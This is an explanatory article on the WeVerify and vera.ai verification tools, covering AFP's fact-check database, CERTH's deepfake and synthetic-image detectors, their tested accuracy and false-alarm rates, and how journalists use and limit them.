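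The first step is the weak point, because a short query may not contain enough information to identify its language. The word "gift", for instance, means a present in English and poison in German. If the software picks the wrong language, the translations will be wrong. It doesn't translate queries in languages outside the main eight.

Users can now see the translations and choose which ones to use. Tagarev's 2025 slides list eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian and Polish. Users who search with translations cannot combine terms with "and" or "or".

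An empty search result doesn't mean that a claim is true, because fact-checkers may not have debunked it. A match can also be out of date. The 2019 design allowed for this by letting fact-checkers add context, such as a note that a claim is false now but used to be true.

### What testers found

Fourteen people tested the database in February 2024, focusing on its multilingual search. They came from European broadcasters and two universities, and most were journalists or innovation specialists. They tried the database in their own time, answered a questionnaire and then discussed it in two online sessions.

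In the evaluation by Teyssou and colleagues, testers found the database easy to use and liked getting relevant results without the clutter of an ordinary search engine. They trusted it because the debunks came from IFCN members. They said they could use it in their work if it had better filters and a clearer overview of the results, and some also wanted alerts about new debunks. Trust and speed mattered most to them. The sessions collected opinions, so they do not show how much time the database saves.

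In response, Ontotext made the translations visible and added a timeline and a chart of related concepts. It also put the fact-checking organisation's name on each result, because the testers cared more about that than about the author's name.

AFP found a more serious problem in its own tests. When its evaluators searched with pictures taken from the database, the image search sometimes missed debunks of the same picture. They noticed this when they compared the results with those from Google's Fact Check Explorer, a free search engine for fact-checks. Ontotext suspected that some images had not been indexed properly. The plugin's automatic checks use the same image search, so they could miss the same debunks.

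The testers had good reason to trust the database's sources. Reliable sources make the results trustworthy, but a journalist can't tell from them whether the search missed other debunks. AFP found the database useful alongside Google's tool, and using both seems sensible.

EU DisinfoLab's researchers had smaller complaints. They found the date search awkward and the results often badly sorted.

### Clusters and a chatbot

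Under vera.ai, Ontotext added tools for studying how false stories develop. One clusters similar claims from different languages and displays them on a timeline. Ontotext is now part of Graphwise, whose page *Check the Fakes or How AI and Knowledge Graphs Bring Information Integrity* uses renewable energy as an example. The misleading claims in German were about whether wind and solar power can restart a grid after a blackout, and whether turbine blades can be recycled. Those in Polish were about the government's record on expanding renewable energy.

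Another tool tags 36 types of event, such as attacks and demonstrations, but only in English texts. Ontotext trained it to recognise three types that are common in disinformation: miracle cures, severe weather and changes in the law.

A chatbot can also search the database and explain which search methods it used. In their report on the final tools, Teyssou and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot doesn't always behave consistently, and EU DisinfoLab's researchers got less from it than from a keyword search. Graphwise therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that the chatbot's answers are factual because it relies on the database's contents.

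### Size and coverage

In their 2021 paper, Tagarev and colleagues counted 32,220 debunks in at least 13 languages from 17 organisations. The total was over 60,000 when WeVerify ended that November, according to the final report on CORDIS. By 28 August 2025, the database had about 190,500 claims.

The latest number is for claims, not debunks, because Ontotext now records the two separately. In 2021 there was almost exactly one claim per debunk, so the comparison is still a reasonable guide to growth. But some of the newer entries contain much less information, because Ontotext collected them through a Google service that supplies the claim, its author and the publisher, but not the full debunk, the appearances or the evidence.

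In the 2025 source list, 26 of the 56 sources have no appearances or evidence. They account for about 24,000 claims, including all those from Austria's national news agency and the Danish fact-checkers TjekDet. Since the image index draws on appearances and evidence, an image search is unlikely to find these claims.

AFP and the American site Snopes together supply about a third of all claims. The database covers almost 80% of the EU's 24 official languages, but some have far fewer entries than others. Teyssou and colleagues also report that it covers well over 70% of IFCN-approved organisations. That figure is hard to reconcile with a list of 56 sources, since Bellingcat put the number of IFCN organisations at more than 160. The percentage may refer to a smaller group, such as the network's European members.

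The database is open to the public, including citizens who want to check something they have read, according to CORDIS's *Fake news*. Keeping it up to date takes constant work, because every fact-checking site organises its articles differently and Ontotext can't collect live data from X or Facebook. In 2025, with vera.ai's funding about to end, Ontotext planned to keep a public version "with selected content" and use it to demonstrate its technology to potential customers. If that version leaves out part of the collection, journalists will be able to conclude even less from an empty search result.

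## Detecting deepfakes and AI-generated images

The Database of Known Fakes only helps with material that somebody has already debunked. For new fakes, WeVerify also worked on a deepfake detector, which was built by CERTH rather than Sheffield. It estimates whether deep learning has altered or replaced a face in an image or video.

It is less clear how much credit WeVerify deserves for the detector. Teyssou and colleagues say WeVerify created it, and CORDIS lists the study behind it among the project's publications. But in *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022) credit AI4Media, another EU project, and the US Paris Tech Challenge award. Since WeVerify and AI4Media both funded the study behind the detector, it probably grew out of WeVerify's research and was finished with other funding.

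### Sorting the faces

A deepfake detector usually starts by cutting the faces out of a video. Face-finding software sometimes cuts out hands, necks or random shapes by mistake. A network trained on these cut-outs learns partly from pictures with no face in them.

Charitidis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation on the DeepFake Detection Task*, noticed that objects mistaken for faces rarely last through a whole video, while real faces usually do. Their software turns each cut-out into a list of 512 numbers and links cut-outs with very similar lists, so that each linked group should contain one person. If 20 sampled frames contain faces, the software then drops any group with ten or fewer cut-outs. This keeps a presenter who appears in all 20 frames and removes a hand that was mistaken for a face in three.

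The groups also help with scoring. If a video shows four people and only one face is fake, averaging the scores for all the faces hides the fake. The team instead averaged the scores for each person separately and used the highest average. With their best network, this raised accuracy from 94.2% to 96.3% on test videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook and others ran.

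The network had been trained on videos from the same competition, with the same kinds of manipulation. On two other datasets it scored only 83.1% and 81.0%. Charitidis and colleagues concluded that detectors generalise poorly to manipulations they have not been trained on, which has remained the main difficulty since.

### How the detector scores a video

The 2022 service works through a video in five steps:

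1. It splits the video into shots of at least 1.5 seconds.
2. It samples up to 64 frames from each shot and cuts out the faces, with a margin around each one because the join between face and background may reveal a swap.
3. It groups the faces by person and discards any group that appears in less than 20% of the shot's frames.
4. Five neural networks each give every face a score between 0 and 1, and the service averages the five.
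5. It averages the scores within each group. The highest group score becomes the shot's score, and the highest shot score becomes the video's.

Suppose a genuine news report has three shots. A presenter scores 0.08 in the opening shot and a witness scores 0.12 in the last. In the middle shot, a minister scores 0.10, but the software also finds the face of a blurred man behind her in three of the ten sampled frames. It scores his face 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, an average of 0.80. The shot therefore scores 0.80, and so does the whole video, although the four people's scores average 0.275.

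Taking the highest score is sensible when a forger has changed only one face, but every extra face adds another chance of a false alarm. If the service wrongly flagged 3% of genuine faces, and these errors were independent, a genuine video with 20 people in it would have a 46% chance of being flagged. The interface shows the score for each face and shot, so a careful user can see which face caused the result.

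### The 2022 tests and what an alarm is worth

Baxevanakis and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine videos passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The service scored 70.31% on the FaceForensics++ dataset, 82.75% on CelebDF and 84.94% on WildDeepfake, a collection of deepfakes from video-sharing sites. DeepWare, a publicly available competing detector, scored 68.77%, 77.54% and 66.96% on the same datasets.

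The CelebDF result is probably the most informative, because none of the five networks was trained on that dataset. One of them was trained on WildDeepfake, which explains much of the large lead on that dataset. The low score on FaceForensics++ came mostly from videos in which someone had changed a person's expression but kept the face. The service scored only about 58% on these, since its training data lacked such examples. It did not support fully synthetic faces. In a worst-case test, an attacker who knew the service's inner workings could reduce its performance to chance.

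Even a detector that is right 85% of the time can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If a newsroom checks 1,000 videos, of which 5% are fake, and the detector is equally accurate on both fake and genuine videos, it will catch about 42 of the 50 fakes. It will also flag about 142 of the 950 genuine videos, so only about 23% of its alarms will be correct.

Fact-checkers choose suspicious videos to check, so the share of fakes among them may well be higher. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, a CERTH team (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined posts that X users had marked as potentially misleading and classified 12.8% of the video cases as AI-generated. At that rate, about 45% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most of the other videos were real footage with a false caption, like the Beirut clip.

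### The detector on real footage

Before vera.ai, only about 80 people had access to the deepfake detector, and AFP advised them not to rely on it for published work because it sometimes marked genuine items as fake. CERTH then retrained it, mainly to recognise face swaps. Teyssou and colleagues report that the retrained detector did well on cryptocurrency scams featuring Elon Musk and a fake advert featuring Taylor Swift.

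At a fact-checking conference in Seoul in June 2023, a speaker showed that the plugin's detector missed a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. The forger had changed the lip movements to match new speech, and the detector's training data didn't include that technique. The plugin now shows users which manipulations the detector covers.

The background-face error in the example above came from later tests, in which the detector flagged blurred people in an Associated Press video of a Kremlin ceremony and others in the crowd at a Trump rally. An experienced fact-checker would probably dismiss both results, but they make the overall score hard to trust. AFP added a warning and now recommends the tool mainly when someone already suspects a face swap.

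### From faces to whole images

Soon after vera.ai began, generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 let anyone make a convincing picture from a written description, with no original for a reverse image search to find. The partners built synthetic image detectors and tested them in six cycles between October 2023 and July 2025.

The main early model, LDM, came from a research group at the University of Naples. In November 2023, a photographer generated images in front of 160 students at a journalism school in Lille while Teyssou and some of the students tried to detect them with the plugin. This and other early tests showed that the detectors did better on images straight from the generator than on copies from social networks, because resizing and compression weaken the traces that the detectors need.

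The partners examined this at a workshop in Amsterdam in January 2024, using hundreds of copies of images, many about the war in Gaza. The resulting paper, *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images* (2024), reports that most detectors get worse the longer an image has been online. Retrieving other copies of the same image improved balanced accuracy by 6.7% on average. AFP therefore tells fact-checkers to find the earliest copy they can.

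Since October 2024, the plugin has also stored every detection with a score of at least 0.70. If another user submits a near-duplicate, the plugin shows the earlier result. This is useful when the first user had a clean copy and the second has a poor one, but it could repeat an incorrect detection.

A model called ADM, added in February 2024, caught more fakes than LDM. But it also flagged a genuine photo of Michelle Obama as a child, so the consortium kept it for internal testing. In a later trial with 34 genuine pictures, ADM wrongly flagged six and LDM did better.

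### The TrueMedia and Viginum tests

The early tests were too small to show which models were safe to release. In the last cycle, AFP ran the detectors on 535 fake and 336 genuine images from a collection published by TrueMedia.org, an American non-profit. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, then tested 2,691 images, almost exactly half of them fake. The table shows how three of the Naples models performed.

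| Model | Fakes caught, TrueMedia | Genuine images flagged, TrueMedia | Fakes caught, Viginum | Genuine images flagged, Viginum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 17.0% | 0.9% | 20% | 2% |
| DINO-multiGen | 64.9% | 5.7% | 65% | 5% |
| B-Free | 66.9% | 14.0% | 66% | 14% |

LDM rarely flagged a genuine image as fake, but it missed about four fakes out of five. DINO-multiGen looks like the better compromise, since it caught nearly as many fakes as B-Free with far fewer false alarms. CERTH's two newer models, ITW RINE and ITW SPAI, caught 53% and 55% of the fakes in Viginum's test and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the genuine images.

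The close agreement between the tests is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Viginum's images included the whole TrueMedia collection. In AFP's test, the software returned errors for up to 22% of the images with some models, often because a file was too large or too small.

Teyssou and colleagues questioned whether LDM's three false positives in the TrueMedia test were mistakes, because all three pictures were badly pixelated and of uncertain origin. One showed a Turkish shooter at the Paris Olympics, and LDM did not flag earlier, sharper copies of that picture. But flagging a blurry copy of a genuine photo is still a mistake, and journalists often have no other copy.

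CERTH introduced verbal labels, such as "strong evidence", to replace the bare probability in the plugin's results. When AFP counted labels instead of scores, LDM detected 285 of the TrueMedia fakes instead of 91, but its false positives rose from 3 to 17.

In Viginum's test, half the images were fake, and 93% of the images that DINO-multiGen flagged as fake were fake. If 5% of the images were fake and the error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of the flagged images would be fake.

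### When a score becomes a political weapon

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photo of her Detroit rally. Other footage confirmed that the photo was genuine. An American academic project set up to detect election deepfakes nevertheless flagged it as AI-generated and took 24 hours to withdraw the result after a person reviewed it.

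One of vera.ai's experimental models made the same mistake. Ordinary users of the plugin didn't have that model, and their version correctly gave the photo a low score. Journalists at France 24 cited this as a clue that the picture was real, which it was. But AFP had designed the tool to help expose fakes, not to confirm that images are real. Because LDM misses so many fakes, a low score is only weak evidence that an image is authentic.

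In July 2025, a photo and two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza went viral, along with accusations that she had staged the scene. The deepfake detector flagged both videos, but nobody had suggested a face swap, so the result had little to do with the accusation. AFP's developers strongly advised the editor in charge not to use the result as proof. If AFP had published the scores, people could easily have treated them as scientific support for the claim of staging, which the detector had not tested.

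Bontcheva and Teyssou had raised the wider problem of misuse in a joint keynote at a University of Amsterdam winter school in January 2023. Its subject was open-source intelligence, or investigation using publicly available material. In its call for participants, *Digital Methods Winter School '23*, the Digital Methods Initiative pointed out that misinformation operations such as "War on Fakes" had already copied the style of these investigations. Teyssou and colleagues credit the keynote and the school with drawing more attention to the risks of misusing verification tools.

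### Restricted access and corroboration

CERTH kept the deepfake detector's code and trained networks private, and gave access only to trusted partners who requested it. Baxevanakis and colleagues explained that publishing the code and networks would make attacks much easier, and that CERTH lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

Under vera.ai, AFP kept registration for similar reasons. Journalists, fact-checkers, investigators and disinformation researchers can apply, and AFP has also accepted some human rights defenders, police and people who protect elections. By the time of the 2025 evaluation, 1,388 people had registered. The EBU lists the synthetic image detector as available on Truly Media too.

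The restriction probably reduces careless use, and it makes it harder for forgers to test their fakes until one passes. But it also makes independent testing harder, which is one reason Viginum's work was valuable.

Newsroom guidelines generally advise against using a detector's score as the only proof, because a false accusation can mislead the public and damage the newsroom's reputation. Journalists instead look for inconsistencies in the picture, its source or its story, and use the detector as additional evidence.

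### Newer generators

Tests published in 2026 suggest that this caution has become more necessary. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports the percentage of images that published versions of RINE, SPAI and B-Free, three model families used in vera.ai, each classified correctly.

| Image generator | RINE | SPAI | B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 98.9 |
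| Midjourney v5 | 68.6 | 84.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 45.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 50.4 | 62.9 | 72.1 |
| Z-Image | 41.1 | 63.1 | 75.6 |

B-Free was almost perfect on the two older generators but much worse on the three newer ones, where RINE did no better than chance. Retraining raised B-Free's accuracy on GPT-Image-2 to only 76.4%. Chrysidis and colleagues found a similar decline over time with images that people had posted on X. The plugin's versions may differ from those tested, but they face the same problem.

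Images that circulate as news are even harder to detect. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had appeared online, many alongside false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. B-Free had the highest balanced accuracy of the ten specialised visual detectors, at 66.6%. It wrongly flagged just 3% of the photographs but caught only 36% of the fakes.

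General-purpose AI models did better on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 79.2%, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging under 2% of the genuine photographs. Some of these models' success comes from knowledge of events rather than traces in the image. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge is useful for old fakes but may help much less with breaking news. Surrounding text also helps. Of 126 fakes that appeared inside a post or collage, Gemini caught 78% with the surroundings included and 60% after Yu and colleagues cropped them out.

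Malachy Browne, who helped found the New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that visual verification would become "extremely challenging". His team publishes its evidence and methods so readers can see how it reached its conclusions.

Fact-checkers also look for watermarks, which some companies build into the output of their generators. Google's AI adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to the videos it generates. During vera.ai's last test cycle, fact-checkers found this watermark by submitting keyframes to Google's detector. One example was a video said to show the wreck of a Rafale fighter jet after a clash between India and Pakistan.

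Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (November 2026) examined a clip that supposedly showed the bridge to Crimea after a Ukrainian drone attack. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark, and a separate commercial detector rated the video 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also compared the clip with an Associated Press photo, in which the railway bridge had a different structure. The damage in the clip changed from one scene to the next, and established news outlets had published no matching pictures. The evidence that the video was fake would have been fairly strong even without the commercial detector's score.

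Google's AI watermark is good evidence that the company's AI made or edited a file, but a genuine photo that was only sharpened with AI may also carry it. An image without the watermark may still have come from another company's generator.

Origin records have similar limits. The plugin's C2PA reader shows a green badge when it can trace a file's signature to a trusted source, and a warning when it can't. Bellingcat's guide shows a real photo that fails this check because its signature doesn't match.
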